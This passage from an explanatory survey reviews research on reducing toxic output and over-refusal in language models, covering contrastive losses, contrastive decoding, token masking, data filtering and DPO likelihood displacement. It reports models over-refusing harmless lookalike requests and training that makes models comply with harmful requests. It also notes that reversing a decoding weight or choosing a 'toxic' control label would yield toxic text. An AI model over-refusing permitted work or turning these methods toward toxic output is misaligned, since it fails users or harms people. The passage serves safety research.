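Their remedy, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), adds a contrastive stage before safety tuning. This stage trains on 500 toxic requests and 250 lookalikes, without answers. At a middle layer, the loss pulls together the hidden states of requests from the same group and pushes apart those from different groups. The layers above stay frozen. Lu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that making the hidden states less similar at this layer lowers an upper bound on the gradient overlap.

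They use a formula called Circle loss. For one pair from different groups and one from the same group, it has the same shape as the contrastive token loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(different-group term − same-group term))

Each term in the loss depends on the cosine similarity of a pair, which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula also weights each pair by how far it is from its target, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model confuses most. With Lu and colleagues' settings and a same-group similarity of 0.8, the loss is 11.6 if the toxic request and the lookalike have a similarity of 0.9, and 0.7 if their similarity is 0.3.

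The table shows how often each model complied with lookalikes from OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 such requests that Lu and colleagues did not use in training:

| Model | Ordinary safety tuning | Lookalikes added to ordinary tuning | DCR, then ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

The middle column shows that adding to the ordinary training data lookalikes with good answers achieved much less than contrasting them with toxic requests. The rate of safe responses to toxic requests fell by one or two percentage points in the larger models and rose from 72% to 81% in the smallest.

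Llama 3's accuracy fell from 45% to 39% on one set of science questions and from 56% to 51% on another, though Lu and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minimal. A judge model preferred its answers to those of the ordinarily tuned version only 46% of the time. The compliance rates may also be slightly too high, because a filter counted any reply without typical refusal phrases as compliance, whether or not it was useful.

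### Why contrast alone may not be enough

Chen, Hao and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (October 2026) that separation at a middle layer may not last. In Llama 2 7B, harmful requests and harmless lookalikes formed distinguishable groups at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. This evidence also comes from two-dimensional pictures.

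Their second finding is that the gradients from training on refusals point in a few shared directions and add up, because refusals tend to resemble one another. These directions also overlap with the gradients for lookalikes, and the overlap is greater when the lookalike is paired with a refusal than with the helpful answer it should get. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore tends to make it more likely to refuse lookalikes too.

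Their method, GOAL, has two parts. The first is a projection:

1. Collect the gradients from harmful requests paired with refusals.
2. Find the ten directions that account for most of them.
3. When training on a lookalike with a helpful answer, remove the part of the gradient that lies along these directions.

If a lookalike's gradient has a component of 4 along a refusal direction and 3 at right angles to it, only the 3 remains. For small steps, the loss falls in proportion to the square of the gradient's length, so each step reduces the loss on this example by 9/25 as much as before. But learning to answer the lookalike no longer moves the weights along the directions associated with refusing. Gradients for harmful requests are unchanged.

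The second part is a Circle loss that separates harmful requests from lookalikes, applied at the final layer instead of a middle one. Chen and colleagues trained three existing chatbots on just 500 examples, of which 100 were lookalikes. The table shows compliance with held-out lookalikes from OR-Bench, as judged by GPT-5.1:

| Training | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chatbot | 62.3% | 26.5% | 20.0% |
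| Ordinary tuning on the same kind of data | 58.1% | 66.0% | 59.0% |
| DCR, retrained | 63.0% | 73.0% | 61.9% |
| GOAL, contrast only | 64.0% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| GOAL, projection only | 66.0% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| GOAL, both parts | 70.1% | 77.0% | 73.0% |

Compared with ordinary tuning, the contrast alone added 3 to 7 percentage points, less than the 6 to 11 from the projection alone, and both together added 11 to 14. The contrast affects what the model learns indirectly, because it rearranges the hidden states while the gradients from refusals keep their usual directions. No general-ability score fell by more than one point, and the chatbots refused harmful requests about as reliably as before.

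DCR did worse here than in its own paper, and on the XSTest questions it did worse than ordinary tuning for two of the three models. The test did not suit DCR well, because Lu and colleagues designed it to come before safety training, whereas Chen and colleagues applied it to chatbots that had already had such training, and used fewer lookalikes. All three chatbots were also more than two years old at the time of the test, so these gains may differ in size on current models.

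### Subtracting a harmful model's scores

Contrast at generation time, or contrastive decoding, changes the logits as the model writes and leaves its weights alone. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, introduced an early version for toxicity. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments and another on 160,000 toxic ones. They called these models the expert and the anti-expert. At every position, all three models score the possible next tokens, and the program combines the scores:

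new logit = original logit + α × (expert logit − anti-expert logit)

Only the difference between the helpers matters, so what they have in common, such as the style of internet comments, cancels out. With α at 2, the value used for toxicity, the driving-test example might look like this:

| Token | Original logit | Expert | Anti-expert | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
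| "tough" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 56% | 95% |
| "pathetic" | 1 | 0 | 3 | −5 | 21% | 0.01% |
| "fine" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21% | 5% |
| "Tuesday" | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3% | 0.6% |

The helpers can also differ by accident. If the anti-expert gave "Tuesday" a logit of −3, the token's new logit would be 3 and its probability 26%. To prevent this, the program first keeps only the top group of tokens that together hold 90% of the original model's probability, which would exclude "Tuesday". CRINGE's limit of k candidates serves the same purpose.

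Liu, Sap and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They measured fluency by having a larger GPT-2 compute the perplexity of the continuations, so a high value suggests awkward text:

| System | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity of the output | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| Anti-expert without an expert | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.25 |
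| Both helpers, small | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| Both helpers, large | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.33 |

The non-toxic expert alone still had a 46.4% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation, so the benefit came from the contrast and not just from using a less toxic model. Human raters also found the combined system as fluent as plain GPT-2 and less toxic, though the gap in toxicity judgements was only 10 percentage points.

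The anti-expert achieved much by itself, but it made the text less fluent. It did poorly at steering text towards a positive tone, because it gave too little guidance on what to write in place of what it steered away from. When the opening was negative, only 4% of continuations became positive, compared with 36% when an expert was added.

With only about 650 comments for each helper, the method reduced toxicity to roughly the level of the best earlier technique. It also worked on a version of GPT-3 that Liu, Sap and colleagues could use only over the internet, where OpenAI provided scores for the 100 most likely tokens. But reversing the sign of α in the formula would make text more toxic, and the researchers warn of this misuse.

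### One model with two opposite prompts

The harmful alternative can come from the same model. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes several techniques that run one model under two different instructions. One of them, ROSE, gives the model a "reverse prompt" that invites bad behaviour, then penalizes the tokens that become likely under it.

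*Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) learns the two prompts instead of using handwritten ones. Each is a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that is placed before the user's message and need not correspond to real words. Training uses 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions, with three sampled replies to each. For the safe prompt, cross-entropy training makes refusals of harmful instructions more likely, and unlikelihood training makes harmful replies less likely. The adversarial prompt is trained to do the reverse. Both prompts are also trained on replies to harmless instructions, so that the model keeps answering those normally. Training takes less than three minutes per model and does not change the model's weights.

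During writing, the program runs the model with each prompt and computes

new logit = logit with safe prompt − α × logit with adversarial prompt

Unlike the DExperts formula, this one also shrinks whatever the two sets of logits have in common. If both prompts give the four logits of the driving-test example, an α of 0.5 halves every logit and raises "Tuesday" from 3% to 9%. Zhao and colleagues always took the top token, so this flattening did not affect their results, but it would matter for a chatbot that picks tokens at random. At an α of 1, all shared preferences would cancel, including those for sensible grammar. This helps explain why safety first improved and then got worse as α increased.

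*Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this work, reports results for seven open models on five sets of harmful requests. When the models were given an ordinary safety instruction, ChatGPT classified an average of 71.4% of their responses as harmless. Contrasting that instruction with no instruction raised the average to 85.4%, and the learned prompts raised it to 92.4%, so two-thirds of the gain required no learned prompts.

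Models with little safety training benefited most. The average rate of harmless responses rose from 50% to 92% for an uncensored version of Llama 2, but only from 92% to 97% for Mistral 7B. The official Llama 2 chatbot already gave harmless responses at least 98% of the time, so it had almost no room for improvement.

The safe prompt was essential. When Zhang and colleagues took the uncensored Llama 2's logits with no prompt and subtracted its logits with the adversarial prompt, only 18% of its responses to one set of requests were harmless. Both sets of logits favoured harmful replies, so subtracting one from the other did not make safe replies likely. CRINGE has the same difficulty when all the likely substitutes for an insult are also insults.

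General ability changed little on average, though one model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%. These checks used ordinary instructions and factual questions, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal.

### What each version needs

| Method | Examples of harm | Harmful helper while writing | Access to the main model | Extra work per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
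| Triplet loss | 10,000 prompts with responses | None | Weights and hidden states | None |
| DCR | 500 requests, plus 1,000 for safety tuning | None | Weights and hidden states | None |
| GOAL | 200 requests | None | Weights, hidden states and the gradient of each example | None |
| DExperts | About 650 to 160,000 comments | A second model | Scores of likely next tokens | About 2 to 3.6 times the writing time |
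| Adversarial Contrastive Decoding | 100 instructions with replies | A second prompt | Input vectors, gradients and logits | A second run of the model for every token |

The training methods require extra computation during training but add none to each reply afterwards. The triplet defence with hard negatives, for example, takes up to 12 hours to train on a single high-end GPU. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that contrastive decoding with two models takes about twice the usual computation, which a busy service would need for every reply. Pairing a large model with a small helper would take less.

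Another way to reduce computation is to use the contrast only when it seems necessary. *CARE* (2025) tests this with a guard model that checks the text as it is generated. If the guard flags a passage, the program deletes it and writes a replacement with contrastive decoding, using an uncensored version of the same model as the harmful alternative. Unflagged replies need only the guard's checks, but any harmful text the guard misses reaches the user.

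The choice of method depends as much on who controls the model as on cost. A company that rents access to someone else's model cannot retrain the model's hidden states, but it may be able to adjust the scores if the provider reveals them. A developer who releases a model's weights publicly can build the triplet defence into them first, but cannot enforce the subtraction, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without that step.

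## Must the model first learn the behaviour it is trained to avoid?

Developers usually begin with pretraining, a long stage in which a language model learns to imitate web text, including abusive text. They then train the model not to be abusive. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, describe this as "learning and then unlearning" undesirable behaviour. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, doubt that the unlearning works, because they think unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining.

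As an objection to contrastive training, this runs together three claims:

- The loss needs harmful examples.
- The loss acts strongly only where the model already gives harmful tokens a substantial probability.
- The model that developers start from has usually already learned to produce harmful text.

The loss needs harmful examples for contrast, but the model being trained need not have written them. In the first round of CRINGE training, the negative examples came from Wikipedia editors, crowdworkers and other chatbots. Some losses act more strongly than others on unlikely tokens, and what the starting model has learned depends on when developers apply the loss.

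### A push that fades along with the harm

In the earlier example, the candidates after "You are a" were "loser", "friend", "person" and "kettle", with logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. Suppose a better-behaved model gives "loser" a logit of −6 and leaves the other three unchanged. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the insult's logit down:

| | Insult's logit is 2 | Insult's logit is −6 |
|---|---|---|
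| Probability of the insult | 61% | 0.05% |
| Push from unlikelihood | 0.61 | 0.0005 |
| Push from CRINGE, with "friend" as the substitute | 0.73 | 0.0009 |
| Push from DPO at the first step, with "friend" preferred and β at 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Unlikelihood's push shrinks by a factor of more than 1,000 and CRINGE's by about 800. Both losses therefore push hardest where the model already favours the harmful token. This is mostly sensible, because a model that almost never writes the insult has little to unlearn. But if a chatbot sampled from these probabilities a million times, it would still write the insult about 520 times, and more training on the same example would hardly reduce that number.

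DPO measures change from the reference model, so at the first step it weights every pair equally, however unlikely the harmful answer is. The claim that contrastive training acts only on bad behaviour the model already shows is therefore true of the token-level losses but not of DPO.

The token-level losses don't need a fully formed habit either. At the start of pretraining, a model's weights are random and its logits are about equal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, unlikelihood would push down an insult's logit with a gradient of only about 0.00002. As the model learns that nouns follow "You are a", the insult's probability rises along with those of other nouns. The push against it rises too, so the loss can curb the habit while it is forming.

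CRINGE would push the insult down by 0.5 from the first step, because the insult and its substitute start with equal logits, but the substitute would be a random token. Adolphs and colleagues assume that the model can already offer reasonable candidates. To do that, the model has to know the language, but it doesn't have to insult people.

Repeated rounds of training do depend on the model misbehaving, because they collect new negative examples from its own replies. After two rounds of CRINGE, the chatbot gave only about one unsafe reply per 1,000 toxic test prompts. If the training prompts draw unsafe replies at a similar rate, a third round would add almost no new negative examples. A model that never misbehaved would gain nothing from this procedure and would not need it. But the procedure would also find no negative examples in a model that misbehaves only on prompts nobody has tried,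 even though that model still needs correcting.

That chatbot had already learned its bad replies from Reddit, so the results show that the loss can weaken behaviour a model has already learned, but not whether it could have kept the model from learning that behaviour.

### Reading harmful text without learning to write it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested prevention more directly. Their method is called Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate, or SLUNG. A classifier first labels each token of the training text as high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and high-risk tokens get one of two others:

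- In the masked version, the loss on a high-risk token is zero, so nothing rewards the model for predicting it.
- In the unlikelihood version, high-risk tokens get the usual unlikelihood loss.

In both versions, the high-risk tokens remain in the text the model reads. Suppose one forum user writes "You are a loser" and another replies "That was uncalled for". SLUNG does not train the model to write "loser", but does train it to predict "uncalled for" after the insult. To do this well, the model has to register that the first message was offensive.

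Masking can suppress harmful words quite strongly. Suppose that 10 of every 100 training sentences that begin "You are a" continue with an insult. Ordinary training would bring the probability of an insult to about 10%. Masked training skips those ten sentences at that position and learns from the other 90, none of which contains an insult. The probability of an insult then falls towards zero, because cross-entropy on the permitted words lowers the probability of all other tokens. The effect is weaker in contexts where nearly every continuation is abusive, because few permitted words are left to learn from.

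Wang and colleagues used OLMo 1B, an open model with one billion parameters whose developers had filtered its training data for toxicity. Starting from a late checkpoint, they repeated the last four billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing about 212 million of them with Reddit text that had failed the developers' filter. Many sentences in those documents were harmless. The classifier rated 97 million tokens as not toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic.

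The masked version treated both toxic groups as high-risk. The unlikelihood version penalized only the definitely toxic tokens and trained on the possibly toxic ones as usual, because penalizing those too had slightly damaged the model. A penalty does more harm than a mask when the classifier is wrong, since it makes the model avoid normal text.

As baselines, Wang and colleagues used the original model, a model trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences, and a model trained on all the Reddit text with cross-entropy. They gave each model 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the output with Perspective API. To test whether each model could recognize toxicity, they trained a linear classifier to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using only the model's final hidden states.

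The original model wrote the least toxic text but was worst at recognizing toxicity. The model trained ordinarily on all the Reddit text wrote significantly more toxic text than any other model. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so improving it seems to require exposure to toxic text. Both versions of SLUNG recognized toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model and produced much less of it. They kept this advantage after further training on 150,000 instructions.

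The models always output their most likely next token, so this test would miss occasional insults. Masking also did not completely prevent toxic output. In a smaller experiment with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, the masked model's output became more toxic as the number of toxic tokens grew, though much less than with ordinary training.

The unlikelihood version improved less on harmless Reddit posts than the masking version did. The original model's perplexity on these posts was 18.78. It fell to 17.14 with masking, 17.41 when the model learned all the Reddit text normally, and 17.91 with unlikelihood. Penalizing toxic Reddit sentences thus lost nearly half of the improvement seen with masking, probably because toxic and harmless sentences share a style. On ordinary text, all the retrained models had a perplexity of about 10.8.

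### Facts about people the model does not name

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues targeted names instead of toxicity. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on short answers about invented authors and marked the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked the models questions about these authors, counted the answers that contained a name, and had GPT-4o judge whether the facts were right.

| Model | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers | Answers with some correct information |
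|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Direct training, names included | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model had never seen these authors, and its 57.5% comes from copying names out of the questions. The SLUNG models avoided even this copying and wrote "she" or "his" instead. They learned facts about the authors and could apply them to a name in the question, though they gave fewer fully correct answers than the directly trained model.

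The masked model's result is more surprising because the model received no penalty for names. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write a token is enough to discourage it. The way masking works supports this. If some training answers begin with a name and others with "She", only those that begin with "She" affect the prediction of the first word, so the model learns to begin with "She".

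### Which methods stand accused

In the SLUNG paper, Wang and colleagues criticise methods that steer a model with control tokens or with a classifier for letting the model learn harmful behaviour first and suppressing it later. Their criticism of contrastive methods, including CRINGE, is different: these methods aim mainly to suppress harmful output, they write, and do not assess or improve the model's understanding of harmful text.

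A model trained with control tokens does learn the behaviour it is meant to avoid. In the version that Korbak and colleagues call conditional training, each sentence of the training text is preceded by a marker that labels it good or bad. The model learns to predict both kinds, and the developer puts the good marker before the prompt when using it. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, wrote the labels in plain English. Their best method lowered the probability of a toxic continuation by about 61%, compared with 17% for filtering out toxic text, but most of that reduction disappeared when they left the non-toxic label off the prompt. One of the labels for toxic text was an instruction to complete it "in a toxic manner", so anyone who can choose the label can ask such a model for toxic text.

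It is less clear that this criticism applies to methods that use a classifier. DIRECTOR, a rival method to CRINGE, rates candidate tokens as the model writes. It trains its language-modelling part only on good examples, so the behaviour it has to suppress comes from the starting model. The same was true of CRINGE, which started from the same chatbot.

SLUNG's unlikelihood version also uses a loss from the family that Wang and colleagues criticize, and applies it during pretraining. This is good evidence that such a loss can act without a separate stage that teaches the model to be toxic. But OLMo had almost finished pretraining on filtered data, so the experiment only tested whether SLUNG could prevent an already fluent model from learning a new behaviour. Wang and colleagues leave training from scratch to future work.

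### Penalizing harm from the first step

Korbak and colleagues had already tried unlikelihood training from random weights in 2023, using models with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of text. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the text, and each model learned from these ratings in one of five ways. The three tasks were to avoid toxic text, to avoid leaking personal information, and to write Python code that follows a style guide.

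Unlikelihood training significantly reduced toxic output, and the resulting model was by far the most resistant when another language model searched for prompts that would provoke abuse, but its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was very low. When the task was to avoid leaking personal information, accuracy matched that of ordinary training, but leaks fell only slightly, and the model was the easiest of all to provoke into leaking. Korbak and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each task, so a strong penalty in one case and a weak one in the other may explain part of the difference.

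Conditional training, the method that most plainly teaches the model to write harmful text, gave the best balance overall. It lowered the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and reduced the model's general abilities only a little, less than any other method did.

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) penalizes toxic tokens with a different loss, the token's log-probability. Its push on an insult's logit grows as the insult becomes less likely, from 0.39 when the logit is 2 to almost 1 when it is −6. Such a loss can ruin a model, as the collapse of the unlimited baseline in the DPO experiments showed. *IF-GUIDE* limits this danger by penalizing at most 2% of the training tokens and continuing to train on the rest with cross-entropy.

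They choose these tokens with influence functions, which estimate how much each training token contributes to a certain kind of output. The scores favour tokens that make toxic output more likely without doing the same for harmless output. The table shows results for a model with one billion parameters, trained from scratch on one billion tokens of web text over four passes:

| Training | Probability of a toxic continuation in 25 attempts | Perplexity |
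|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Ordinary, after removing toxic documents | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| Ordinary, followed by DPO | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Penalty on toxic tokens | 6.5% | 22.2 |

The same classifier selected the toxic examples for the influence scores and graded the output, which makes the penalty look more effective than it is. A second classifier, built to detect veiled insults and stereotypes, measured a smaller but still large improvement, from 56.3% to 23.0%, compared with 40.6% for DPO. The penalty also made the model noticeably less fluent.

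This method still requires some model to learn the harmful behaviour first, because the influence scores have to come from a model that has already learned from the toxic text in the ordinary way. The large model itself doesn't have to learn it. A model with 160 million parameters can supply the scores for much larger models, with only small differences in the results.

### Leaving the text out, or rewriting it

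A simpler way to prevent a behaviour is to remove the text that teaches it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole medical documents, masking the loss on medical tokens, and replacing those tokens with a placeholder.

Removing tokens worked best, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained this way predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about a 30th. Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical text, as an attacker might, and counted the tokens needed to restore the ability. They compared the results with those for a leading unlearning method, which trains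 a finished model to lose its knowledge. Restoring the ability took 1.5 times as many tokens after removing documents as after unlearning, 3 times as many after masking and 13 times as many after removing tokens.

Masking did worse than removal here because the model still reads the masked tokens and can learn from them as context. Masking did well in SLUNG for the same reason, since this context helps a model recognize insults, but it is a problem when the aim is to keep the model ignorant. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar limit for corrupted text. Masking the loss on corrupted tokens failed because the model still read them when making every later prediction, whereas marking them as unreliable for those predictions helped.

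Filtering medical knowledge out of a model's training data can make it better at learning to refuse medical questions, but in Rathi and Radford's experiments this depended on the filtering method. After a short course of refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The masked model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained without medical documents barely distinguished medical questions from others and refused many ordinary ones.

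Maini and colleagues prefer to rewrite harmful text. They turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned other harmful passages into requests with polite refusals, or into lessons in ethics. They also inserted a special tag into harmful text so that a search procedure could avoid continuations likely to produce the tag. Together, these measures lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but modestly increased over-refusal.

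Several more recent papers also add to the training text or rewrite it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserts regular reflections on safety into the pretraining text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic passages and reports that models trained on the rewritten text are substantially less toxic, though the rewriting can lose sarcasm and emotional force. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones.

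Training on safe text alone has done poorly in this line of work. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe text and added the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four straight after pretraining. Starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models. These results suggest that a model benefits from learning the language before it learns how to handle harmful requests. The models with later starts did not learn harm first, because the opening phase contained only safe text.

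### When more toxic data helped

The strongest evidence in favour of learning first comes from Li and colleagues, the researchers who mixed 4chan posts into clean pretraining text. The posts that made the untreated models more toxic also made the toxicity easier to remove. The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one for which 4chan supplied 10% of the data. The figures are toxicity scores out of 100 on RealToxicityPrompts:

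| Later treatment | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good instruction data | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

As the model writes, steering shifts its internal activations by a fixed amount in the direction that separates harmless text from toxic text. With every treatment, the model that started out more toxic ended up less toxic.

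The reversal is largest with DPO. The general-purpose preference pairs that barely changed the clean model lowered the other model's score by 33 points, with almost no extra loss of general language ability. That score could have fallen further because the model had more bad behaviour to remove, but this does not explain why it fell below the clean model's score.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents toxicity. A network has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. Suppressing a rare concept then damages the concepts that share its direction. In their toy network, a concept overlapped less with others as the training data contained more examples of it. In the language models, linear classifiers on the internal activations detected toxicity better after training with 25% 4chan data. The average gain was only about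 one percentage point, but the classifiers became highly accurate for more parts of the network, and steering acts on those parts.

The result was shown only in models with one billion parameters, trained on at most 26 billion tokens. The benefit also did not keep growing as the share of 4chan data rose. At 20%, the score after DPO was 16.0, higher than at 10%. Strong steering harmed the 4chan model's command of language more than the clean model's. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with medium steering, which both scored about 20. The 4chan model still did better, with a perplexity of 14.2 compared with 15.2.

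Adversarial prompts gave a less clear result. Without steering, an automatic attack succeeded on 82% of requests to the 4chan model and 80% of requests to the clean one. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5% and 46%. The extra toxic data therefore helps only if the steering stays in place. A developer who publishes the weights before any such treatment would release a more toxic model.

Rathi and Radford argue that their success with filtering does not contradict this, because a model that has never seen medical terms can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. As evidence, they report that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as an unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Toxic text, they say, mostly uses words that the model has seen in harmless places, so the model has to know how people use them.

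SLUNG might teach a model to recognise toxic text, as Li and colleagues want, without making the base model toxic. But Wang and colleagues did not apply DPO or steering to their models, so their results do not show whether training on masked toxic text makes later detoxification easier.

### The loss or the timing?

The most direct way to separate the two is to apply the same loss early and late, as Coalson and colleagues did with their penalty. When used from scratch, the penalty cut the probability of a toxic continuation by a factor of 7 to 10, depending on the model, and raised perplexity by 4% to 29%. When used on models that had already finished ordinary pretraining, it cut that probability by a factor of 4 to 11 and raised perplexity by at most 6.5%. By these measures, learning the behaviour first was not a major disadvantage.

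Korbak and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with conditional training. Their score for leaked personal information was 0.0013 with feedback throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half only, and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. Attackers needed ten rounds of searching for prompts to draw as much unwanted text from the model that had feedback throughout as they drew from a late-trained model in one round. But the models that received feedback later also received less of it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. In practice, later feedback usually also means less feedback, because developers spend far less computation on later training than on pretraining.

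Early training may matter more for whether good behaviour lasts. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), recent studies found that models trained for safety during pretraining retain it substantially better through later fine-tuning than models that learned it only after pretraining. The paper also transfers safety from a small model of this kind to a larger one, which could save developers from having to pretrain the large model again.

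The contrastive losses do not require a model that already behaves harmfully. They do need harmful examples, and unlikelihood and CRINGE have little effect where the model already gives those examples low probability. But Korbak and colleagues used unlikelihood from random weights, before the model had learned any behaviour. CRINGE and DPO are usually applied later because CRINGE needs sensible substitutes and DPO needs a reference model. A fluent model that does not behave harmfully could supply both.

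Developers therefore don't have to start from a model with bad habits. They do so mostly because ordinary pretraining produces such models. Whether this is a bad choice seems to depend on the kind of harm. The filtering results support never teaching a model dangerous technical knowledge. But abuse consists of ordinary words used cruelly, and a model that has read none of it is worse at recognizing it and, in Li and colleagues' experiments, responds less to DPO.

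## Can pushing one answer down have effects nobody intended?

Contrastive training can make a preferred answer less likely, and it can lead a model to comply with requests it used to refuse. Some of these effects come from the loss, which depends on the gap between the two answers' probabilities and not on how probable either answer is. Others come from the training pairs, from which the model can learn things nobody intended.

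### A lower loss for a less likely answer

Suppose the reference model gives a preferred answer a log-probability of −10 and a rejected answer −12, and DPO training with β = 0.1 lowers these to −15 and −30. The margin between them grows by 13, from 2 to 15, and the loss falls from 0.69 to log(1 + exp(−1.3)), or 0.24. But the preferred answer is now about 148 times less likely (exp(5) ≈ 148). The loss fell only because the rejected answer became about 66 million times less likely.

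The same loss could have come from quite different outcomes:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −12 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Both answers fall | −15 | −30 | 15 | 0.24 |
| Only the rejected answer falls | −10 | −25 | 15 | 0.24 |
| The preferred answer rises | −5 | −20 | 15 | 0.24 |

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the first of these outcomes likelihood displacement. It occurs when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. This is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that observed it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes it as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

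The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so if both answers become less likely, other answers must become more likely. In the example, the two answers started with a combined probability of only about 1 in 19,000, so losing that alone would hardly matter. But all answers depend on the same weights, so a training step that makes one refusal less likely also tends to lower the probability of thousands of similar refusals, which together may hold most of the probability. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as the same refusal reworded, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

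A wide margin can also leave a model's behaviour unchanged. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Portuguese-language chatbot from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to rank the preferred answer first in nearly every training pair, yet the replies it wrote did not change, even for prompts from the training data. DPO scores two finished answers, but a chatbot has to write its answer one token at a time. If the chance of opening with "Sorry" rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the margin grows by about 7, but the model will still nearly always open with something else.

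### When "No" loses to "Yes"

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, even though it pushes that answer up as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. The explanation lies in the token vectors that turn a model's hidden state into logits.

Suppose these vectors are (−2, 0) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, which is (1, −1). A shift of (0.5, −0.5) changes the logit of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +1. If the probabilities were 85% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", they become 53%, 1% and 46%. "No" is further ahead of "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most. This happens because the vectors for the two negative words are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes "No" negative.

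Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and used answers of one token. The table gives averages over ten runs, measured where the preferred token's probability had dropped furthest:

| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
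| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | Mainly "Yes" and "No" with different spacing or capitals |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | Variants of "yes" |

The drop in the last row is the largest but does the least harm, because the probability only moved to other ways of writing "yes". Earlier work had attributed displacement to long answers or to interference between training examples. Neither can explain these results, since each answer was one token long and there was only one training example.

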